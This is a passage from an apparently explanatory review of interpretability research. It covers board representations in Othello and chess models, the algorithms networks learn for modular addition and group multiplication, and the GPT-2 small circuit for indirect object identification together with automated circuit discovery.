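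The second measure, distinction, uses two openings that lead to different boards. It tests whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal from one board but not the other. Suppose three continuations are legal only from the first board. The model accepts two of them after the first opening and rejects them after the second, but it does the same with one continuation that is legal from both boards. Its recall is 2/3 because it found two of the three true differences. Its precision is also 2/3 because two of the three differences in its output are true.

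Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to both of the released Othello models:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model, which most interpretability studies use, scored almost perfectly, but the championship model did no better than an untrained network at treating identical boards alike.

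Part of this failure might come from the 1% threshold. Human players avoid bad moves, so a model of their games gives many legal moves a low probability, and small fluctuations could move them across the threshold. But Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on a threshold. They let the models play and replaced some of the moves with random legal ones. When they replaced 1% of moves, only 66% of the championship model's games stayed legal to the end, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% did. The synthetic model kept 97% of its games legal with 10% of moves replaced, and 99% with 50% replaced.

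Li and colleagues had already found that their probes were less accurate on the championship model, where the lowest error was 9.4%, than on the synthetic one, where it was 1.7%. But these error rates gave no sign that a few unexpected moves would make one model's performance collapse. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models almost always predicted valid turns, but the one trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 on compression, compared with 0.50 for one trained on random routes.

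### Training new Othello models

All the results so far on mine and theirs came from one set of weights. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained new models with one to eight layers. The eight-layer model closely reproduced the earlier result, with linear probes at most 75.8% accurate for black and white but up to 99.5% accurate for mine and theirs.

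Even a network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from single-layer models. Editing the board representation in these models did not change the predicted moves as expected, because the network didn't use that information in the way the edit required. Edits did work in a model with four layers and one head. In the eight-layer model, they worked best in the middle layers and had no visible effect in the last two, even though probes on those two layers were close to their highest accuracy.

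*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the synthetic data, each model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary text usually made no difference or made the results worse. Error rates rose to about 3% to 6% when the models had to predict two moves in a row.

The study then tested whether different models represent games similarly by fitting a linear mapping from one model's final activations to another's and measuring how well they aligned. On synthetic games, the similarity ranged from about 73% to 97%. The study presents this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but that conclusion goes too far. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal predictions about 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games.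 Two models could also match closely because both record the same moves, without either tracking the colours. The low error rates do show that success at the task doesn't depend on one architecture.

MetaOthello changed the rules of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Chawla and colleagues trained models on single games and on mixtures of two. In all of the models, linear probes could read whether each square was mine, yours or empty. In the mixed models, using a probe trained on one game to edit the model's internal board in the other worked almost as well as using that game's own probe. The network therefore seems to use largely the same representation for both games.

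A third variant kept the standard rules but scrambled the tokens, so that the token for one square in the standard game stood for another in the variant. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03, but applying a single rotation to the whole space in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98. A rotation this flexible can also make random directions look alike, so Chawla and colleagues applied the same method to shuffled probes as a baseline. The shuffled probes reached 0.68, well below the 0.98 for the real ones.

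Mixing two games also creates sequences that are legal in both but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced what determines whether the network predicts moves for the standard game or for the variant that flips only the ends of a line. It depends mainly on the MLP in the fourth layer and one attention head in the fifth. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the standard game's share of the probability was 48% before any intervention. Steering this small circuit raised the share to 68% or lowered it to 1%, depending on the direction.

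### Chess, with games between people

The results from the championship Othello model left it unclear whether the problem was using human games or having too few of them. To find out, Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the larger of the two Othello collections. The models read and wrote standard chess notation one character at a time. The larger model, with 16 layers and 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. By the tenth turn, all 100 sampled games differed from every game in the training data.

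Linear probes on the chess model identified a square's contents with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labeling pieces "mine" and "yours" rather than "white" and "black", but he trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. On White's moves, "mine" means the same as "white". The high accuracy therefore shows that the board is linearly readable on each player's turns, but not which of the two labelings the model uses.

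To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Karvonen found a piece that it was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The proportion of its moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. This test is less demanding than the one in Othello. Most moves by other pieces are legal with or without the deleted piece, so much of the improvement could come from the model no longer choosing that piece. As a side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

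Human games, unlike random ones, reflect differences in skill. A probe on the trained model could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the model's average activations in games between weak players from its average in games between strong ones, and used the difference to steer the model. Against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, steering raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2% on boards that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% from the normal starting position. One possible explanation is that random openings resemble beginners' play, so the model continues in that style unless it is steered away from it.

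### Opponents that look for mistakes

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. They consider a model sound only if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample shows that a model is unsound. They trained 24 chess models on six datasets and had them play Black against a program that tries to cause illegal moves. On each turn, the program picks the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

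None of the models was sound. One trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. A model trained on the 16 million Lichess games failed in about 39% of games that started from openings in its training data, but in 86% of games that started after 30 random moves by each player. Models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, so the usual measure barely reflected these failures.

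Balogh and Jelasity also question whether the board that a probe can read from a model's activations affects its moves. Training a model to report the board as well as predict moves hardly improved its soundness. An opponent that tried to maximize the board probe's errors was often worse at inducing illegal moves than one that moved at random. Against this opponent, about 81% of the Lichess model's illegal moves were illegal even on the board the probe read, so the correct information was often available when the model made the mistake.

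This seems to contradict Karvonen, whose edits changed the model's moves. The choice of layer may explain much of the difference. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, while Karvonen found it most accurately in the middle to late layers, well before the end. Hazineh and colleagues had already found that edits near the end of Othello-GPT had no effect, even though probes there were accurate. A chess model may also have finished using the board by the last layer, even if probes can still read it there. Settling this would require interventions on the earlier layers of Balogh and Jelasity's models.

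The two results can also both be true. A network may use its board representation in most positions and still have gaps that an adversary can find. The same could apply to the synthetic Othello model. When Vafa and colleagues replaced its moves with the legal moves to which it gave the lowest probability, at least 96% of games stayed legal. But Balogh and Jelasity found that in chess this kind of attack was usually about as weak as random play, so the Othello result doesn't show that the model would withstand a stronger attack.

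### The board as an answer key

Othello and chess can also be used to test interpretability methods, because the true board is always known. Nobody has a complete list of the features an SAE should find in a language model, but in Othello a researcher can check whether an entry in its learned dictionary is active exactly when, say, E3 holds one of the current player's discs. Karvonen and colleagues proposed measuring progress this way in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (2024).

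Robert Huben and colleagues reported in 2024 that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) found only 9 of 180 board-state features in Othello-GPT. Linear probes trained on labelled boards find nearly all of this information, so the network clearly contains it. However, people chose which board states to count, so an SAE that missed "E3 is mine" but found a neuron's actual rule for a legal diagonal would score badly even though it had found something real.

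Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a different ground truth, the legality of each move. They looked for signs of illegal moves in Othello-GPT's activations without training on labelled examples. Their detector measures how far the activation vector moves from one turn to the next and compares the turns before and after a given move. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scores the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. With SAE activations, the same measure reached about 75% for the best of eight types of SAE. Even then, the scores for legal and illegal moves overlapped considerably, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether the signal affects what the model does.

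They also measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, which rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. The original paper's 0.01% error rate is consistent with this because it counted only the top prediction. A model whose top prediction is almost always legal can still produce illegal games if its moves are sampled from all its predictions.

### Which findings depend on one network

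The linear encoding of squares as "mine" or "yours" has also been found outside the original model. Hazineh and colleagues found it in models of several sizes, and Chawla and colleagues found it in models trained on other rules. Both groups could use it to change the predicted moves. Nanda mentions that Haoxing Du had seen the same encoding in networks that play Go. Networks trained on lists of chess moves also develop a readable representation of the board, but the evidence that they use it is mixed.

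The more detailed findings come mostly from the synthetic Othello-GPT. These include the layer-1 rule about A4, the 913 neurons with simple descriptions and the signal for illegal moves. Other training runs may well develop similar rules, but the particular neurons would probably differ. The near-perfect compression and distinction scores also come from that one model. The contrast with human games comes from a single pair of Othello models, which differed in the amount of data as well as its source. Hazineh and colleagues' edits also worked better in early positions, which partly supports the finding that the network relies less on the board late in the game.

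Even the repeated results cover a narrow range. Chawla and colleagues used one architecture and one random seed for all their models. Nanda warns that Othello-GPT probably has far more capacity than its task requires, while language models have too little for theirs. A network with spare capacity can represent every square with its own clean direction and every local pattern with its own neuron, so models with less capacity for their task may not show such tidy results.

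## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

Networks that learn one arithmetic operation are small enough that a critic can rerun the whole experiment, even with a hundred different seeds. The best-known one has about 230,000 weights, roughly a hundredth as many as Othello-GPT. Researchers have still disagreed about how such networks get the right answer.

### Clock arithmetic and grokking

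Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network receives the two numbers as arbitrary tokens, with nothing to show that 4 comes after 3, and has to predict their modular sum.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

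Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. The network grokked only with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the network had learned:

1. Turn each number into a point on a circle, so that a becomes (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
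2. Combine the two points with the angle-sum identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and sin(w(a+b)) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Repeat this for several frequencies and add the scores.

On a 12-hour clock with frequency 1, each hour is a turn of 30°. The number 10 is at 300°, or (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). For their sum, the identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the point at 30° and stands for 1.

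| Possible answer | Score at frequency 1 | Score at frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With frequency 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 12 and 2 score almost as well as the correct answer, 1. At frequency 5, each hour is a turn of 150°, so neighbours are far apart. When we add the two scores, the best wrong answers (3 and 11) get half the correct answer's total.

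The real network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. The formula with those five explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on unseen pairs fell by about 80%, which suggests that the leftover 5% was mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing any other frequency did not hurt it.

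They then used two measures to examine checkpoints from earlier in training. Restricted loss measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and excluded loss measured how well it did on the training pairs without them. The network memorised the training pairs during the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the rotation circuit, although its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped afterwards, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers.

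Barez and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely for grokking. But the measures require knowing the finished circuit, so they could not have predicted when the jump in generalisation would come. Barez and colleagues also describe a later explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one that achieves the same result with smaller weights. This explanation correctly predicted that, under some conditions, a network can lose its general solution after learning it.

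### The pizza algorithm

The rotation method has to multiply numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies the vectors it copies by weights that also depend on the input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks with fixed, equal attention weights. It names the rotation method the clock algorithm and reports a different one, which it names the pizza algorithm.

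A pizza network places the numbers on a circle in the same way, but then averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, directly across the centre. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the line through these two midpoints, and every other sum has its own line. The network therefore has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on.

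Absolute values are enough for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which is the same on both sides. They are also easy to compute with neurons that replace negative results with zero, because one such neuron for x and another for −x add up to |x|. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock score. The pizza algorithm therefore separates right answers from wrong ones less clearly when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. It gives the correct answer a score of 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the clock algorithm gives it 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm fails completely for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, whose midpoints are at the centre. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors. Their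 pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

They used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. One compares the effect of a tiny change to the first number's vector with the effect of the same change to the second's. A pizza network's output depends only on the sum of the vectors, so the effects should match. The similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The other measures how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation across all pairs. This ratio should be low for a pizza network, and it was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

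Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. The algorithm the networks usually learned switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Many networks fitted neither description. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers on clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

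### Matrices for shuffling five objects

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which any two combine into another in the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. Another is S5, the 120 ways to shuffle five objects. The order of shuffles matters in S5, because swapping the first two objects and then reversing the last four gives a different result from reversing the last four first.

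In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve group multiplication tasks with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For shuffles of five objects, this can be a 5 × 5 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if the object in place j moves to place i, and 0 otherwise. The trace of this matrix, the sum of its diagonal, is the number of objects that stay in place. It is 5 for the shuffle that moves nothing and at most 3 for any other.

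In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and takes the trace. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

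Chughtai and colleagues focused on irreducible representations, the basic ones from which all others are built. Their main S5 network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, used two of them. The "sign" representation is 1 or −1, depending on whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation is the 5 × 5 grid with a redundant dimension removed, which lowers every trace by 1. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The team could also recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the neurons, and removing the standard representation's version of that matrix made the network perform worse than guessing.

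*A Toy Model of Universality* reports that networks trained on seven groups all used circuits based on the groups' representations, but which representations they used, and how many, varied between random seeds. The paper concludes that networks draw on a common family of circuits, and that studying one network does not show which of these circuits another will use.

### The case for cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup for S5 and S6 (the group of permutations of six objects) but came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign representation.

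Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the full one. For example, the shuffles that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup of S5. Its cosets divide all 120 shuffles into five sets of 24 according to where that object ends up.

Suppose a neuron checks whether two shuffles in a row move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves it to some place i, and the second fills place 1 with whatever is in some place j. The object arrives in place 1 only if i = j. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the first shuffle adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's input, for i from 1 to 5, and the second adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, for j from 1 to 5. The total is 2(i − j), which is zero exactly when the places match. If the neuron is active, the object is not in place 1. The neuron is also inactive when the total is negative, so the network needs other neurons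 to cover those cases. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final place, the network can identify the combined shuffle by elimination.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. Over 99% of the neurons grouped their inputs at least partly by the cosets of some subgroup, and most did so almost perfectly. The researchers then tested the explanation by intervening on the S5 networks. Reversing the sign of the contributions from both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, as expected if only a sum of zero matters, but reversing just one reduced it to 0%. Replacing the neurons' usual nonlinearity with the absolute value, which is nonzero for every mismatch, greatly reduced the remaining error. They argue that the matrix explanation does not predict this.

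Their paper thanks Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### Why both explanations fit

Some of the evidence that networks use matrices supports the use of cosets equally well. Suppose the correct answer puts five objects in the order 2 1 3 4 5 and a wrong answer puts them in the order 2 1 3 5 4. The orders agree in three places, so a network that counts shared cosets would give the wrong answer 3 points. A network that uses the standard matrices would give it a trace of 3 − 1 = 2, because three objects stay in place when one shuffle is followed by the reverse of the other. The two methods' scores differ by 1 for every answer, so the same answer wins either way, and researchers cannot tell from the output scores which method the network uses.

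Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained another 100 networks on S5 and found that both sides had correctly described individual neurons but missed how they fit together. Each neuron's weights came from one irreducible representation and were also constant on cosets.

The standard representation acts on four-dimensional space, which has room for five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. Its matrices permute these vectors just as the shuffles permute the objects. Wu and colleagues found that a neuron's input weight for a shuffle can be computed by applying the shuffle's matrix to one of these vectors and measuring the result along a fixed direction. The weight comes from a single representation because only that representation's matrix is applied. It is constant on cosets because all shuffles in a coset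 send the vector to the same place.

A full circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation, with five vectors, needs 25 neurons. Its product with the sign also uses 4 × 4 matrices but needs at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues in the earlier work.

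### Explanations tested as proofs

Wu and colleagues also tested the explanations by using them to prove how accurate each network is. Trying every pair of shuffles gives the exact accuracy. If an explanation is correct, a program should be able to guarantee nearly the same figure with less computation, by checking an idealised version of the network and then calculating how far the real one can deviate from it.

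Trying all the pairs took 2.2 seconds on average, and the vector-based proof took 0.75. The vector-based proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks but guaranteed nothing for about half of them. Many of those lacked some of the vector pairs or used inconsistent directions. The program based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of the coset explanation, since turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic.

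They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions' success was therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although their failure could have counted strongly against it.

Theoretical work later supported part of the matrix account. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. Their networks square each neuron's input and train on the complete table of answers, so the proof does not directly cover the networks in the dispute. It also doesn't imply that the weights are constant on cosets.

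### Two attempts at unification

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, a group centred on McGill University, argued that the known solutions to modular addition were all versions of the same method. They compared these solutions to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a calculation on a large clock into calculations on smaller ones. For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. If those remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10.

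Addition modulo a prime such as 59 can't be split into additions with smaller moduli, but a network can do something similar. Each frequency arranges the 59 numbers around a circle in a different order, and a neuron is active for a stretch of neighbouring numbers on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. The correct answer is the number common to the approximate cosets from all the frequencies.

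McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. According to their formula, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's score exceeds every other answer's by more than 0.5 points. A modulus ten times larger needs only two more frequencies. This is consistent with the handful of frequencies researchers usually find. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no trainable vectors for the numbers, which learns nearly every frequency for reasons McCracken and colleagues do not know.

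The trained networks had one to four layers and included Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza designs. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings when the neurons were replaced with simple waves fitted to their activity. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

The account convincingly describes what the solutions have in common, but does so by leaving out how a network combines the two numbers, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. The claim that it extends to other groups is weaker, because it relies on Stander and colleagues' result for shuffles, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete, and because McCracken and colleagues did not test any groups between the two extremes of modular addition and shuffles.

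In the follow-up study, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had put online. They took all the neurons that shared a frequency and examined the shape that their combined inputs formed over all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the shape was a filled disc. Averaging two points on a circle produces this shape, whereas the clock algorithm should have produced only the disc's rim.

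Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results for both kinds of attention. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their vectors, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead. The disc is a flattened projection of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all these networks as one family. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

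This undermines the claim that the downloaded clock network adds angles before its first layer of neurons. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. They concern how the whole network responds to changes and how its final scores depend on a − b, which can differ between two networks even if both form the same shape at one stage. The many networks without clean circles are also a harder test of universality than the two downloaded ones.

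### Full access and public code

Everyone in these disputes had all the weights, every possible input and an exact mathematical description of the task. They disagreed because they chose to measure different things and expected different levels of detail from an explanation. If several explanations can be defended even under these conditions, finding one that fits is weak evidence that it is the only one. This applies even more to claims about language models, such as the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where training with a different seed might also produce a different circuit.

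Public code and networks let researchers narrow the disagreement. Chughtai and colleagues had released their code, and Stander and colleagues reproduced the experiment closely enough that differences in task or design could not explain their different conclusions. Wu and colleagues used the same design again. Zhong and colleagues' uploaded networks let later researchers challenge the clock interpretation on one of its original examples. This work required little computing power but a lot of mathematics and patience. Stander and colleagues describe their project as "quite challenging" despite their advantages.

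Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the initial weights might reveal which representations a network would learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this for modular addition. Frequencies compete within each neuron, and which one dominates depends on how strong each is at the start and how well its phases line up across layers.

Other papers have used the same tasks for new purposes. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested whether small networks capture general ideas such as subgroups and commutativity, and found evidence that they can. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) examines the coset question in networks that track a changing state. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) keeps Stander and colleagues' task, model and training setup but adds harder formulas, such as aba⁻¹.

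## GPT-2 small and the circuit for indirect objects

Researchers can't test a language model on every possible input, as they can with a network that adds numbers, so those looking for circuits in one usually pick a narrow behaviour and write a set of prompts that brings it out. In the most familiar example, GPT-2 small continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

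### Why so many people studied the same model

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers at each position. Much better language models existed by 2022, but this one was free to download, could handle ordinary English sentences and ran on almost any computer. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran it on 300 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and recorded its activations on a laptop in about ten minutes.

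GPT-2 small's size also makes thorough experiments practical. It has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers, and a researcher can disable each one in turn and run the model again. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) did this with GPT-2 small in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, but not with the two larger models they studied, which have roughly a million connections each.

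Each study then made the next one easier. Wang and colleagues published their code and prompt templates, and others later released SAEs for the model. Two members of the team kept working on the model. Alexandre Variengien co-wrote a study of how it completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the paper on ACDC, an automatic circuit finder. By 2026 the existing literature was itself a reason to choose the task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, for example, wanted to compare their results with earlier findings about the circuit.

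### How the circuit finds "Mary"

A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names so far (John, Mary, John), drop any name that appears twice, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues found heads that roughly carry out these steps. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.

| Class of head | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | The word before this one was "John" |
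| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | The position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | The same position, found by way of "and" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Which name and position to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary", which raises its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" with the sign reversed, which lowers its score |
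| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | A name, mainly when the name movers are disabled |

The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. The induction heads get the same information less directly, by using the record that the previous token heads left at "and" to attend to that word, as in the "Barack Obama" example. But their output serves as a pointer to the first "John" instead of raising the score of "and". Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens.

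The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final word, "to". They attend mostly to the second "John" and copy the information that the earlier heads wrote there. Their output makes the name movers give much less weight to "John", so the name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy her name to the output.

To find these connections, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then inserted one head's output from the copy into the original run, but only along the direct path to the component they were studying, and held the other heads fixed. They measured how this changed the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John". A large drop meant the path mattered. They found the name movers first, then the heads that influence the name movers,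 and so on.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate these signals, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts in which one signal or both pointed the wrong way:

| Signal reversed | Gap between "Mary" and "John" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 |
| Name | 1.77 |
| Position | −0.99 |
| Both | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model prefer "John", so position matters more than the name. The signal seems to depend on the distance between the two Johns, because adding words at the start of the sentence left the gap almost unchanged.

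Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they disabled all three at once, and the gap fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over. They labelled the eight strongest as backups, although only four of them normally behave much like name movers. Even head 10.7, which usually lowers the score for "Mary", began to raise it. They suspected that training with dropout had made the model robust to missing parts, but they did not test this. Because of these backups, a researcher who disables a head in GPT-2 small and sees little change can't conclude that the head was doing nothing.

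### Where the 87% comes from

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one on average. (On a prompt with exactly that gap, the right name is about 35 times as likely.) Wang and colleagues then disabled every head outside the circuit and measured the gap again. The result differed from the full model's by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness is

(3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 = 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 87%.

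The researchers disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that used the same template but three different names. This removes the information about which name is repeated and keeps the information about grammar. They left the MLP layers on. Disabling any single MLP layer except the first does little harm, but the model can't do the task when all the later ones are disabled together. The 87% therefore describes what the heads can do with MLP layers that nobody had explained.

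A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, did even better on faithfulness. Its gap was within 0.1 of the full model's. But measuring faithfulness alone doesn't reveal that the full model can use its backups when the name movers are disabled, while the 13-head circuit has none.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then checking whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original gap. The 13-head circuit did about as badly on this search. They reported the failure and did not present the circuit as a full account.

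### A hand-made circuit as the answer key

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of experiments and intuition. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections. Their program, ACDC, works as follows:

1. Take a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of corrupted prompts that do not.
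2. Start at the output. For each connection leading into it, replace the value that flows along the connection with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a chosen threshold, delete the connection permanently.
4. Repeat for every component that is still connected, working back to the input.

On the task about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. In an example run on IOI, every head it kept was in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

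Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two other methods, treating the hand-made circuits as correct. They counted how many of the circuits' connections each method found and how many others it included. They called these metrics imperfect, but later researchers have made similar comparisons. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), for instance, reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with the original IOI results.

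When an automatic method disagrees with the published circuit, either could be wrong. Suppose a new method finds 24 of the circuit's 26 heads, plus four others that do contribute but were missed in the original work. Those four would count as errors, and a worse method that missed them would score higher. This is a realistic worry because the circuit failed its own completeness test.

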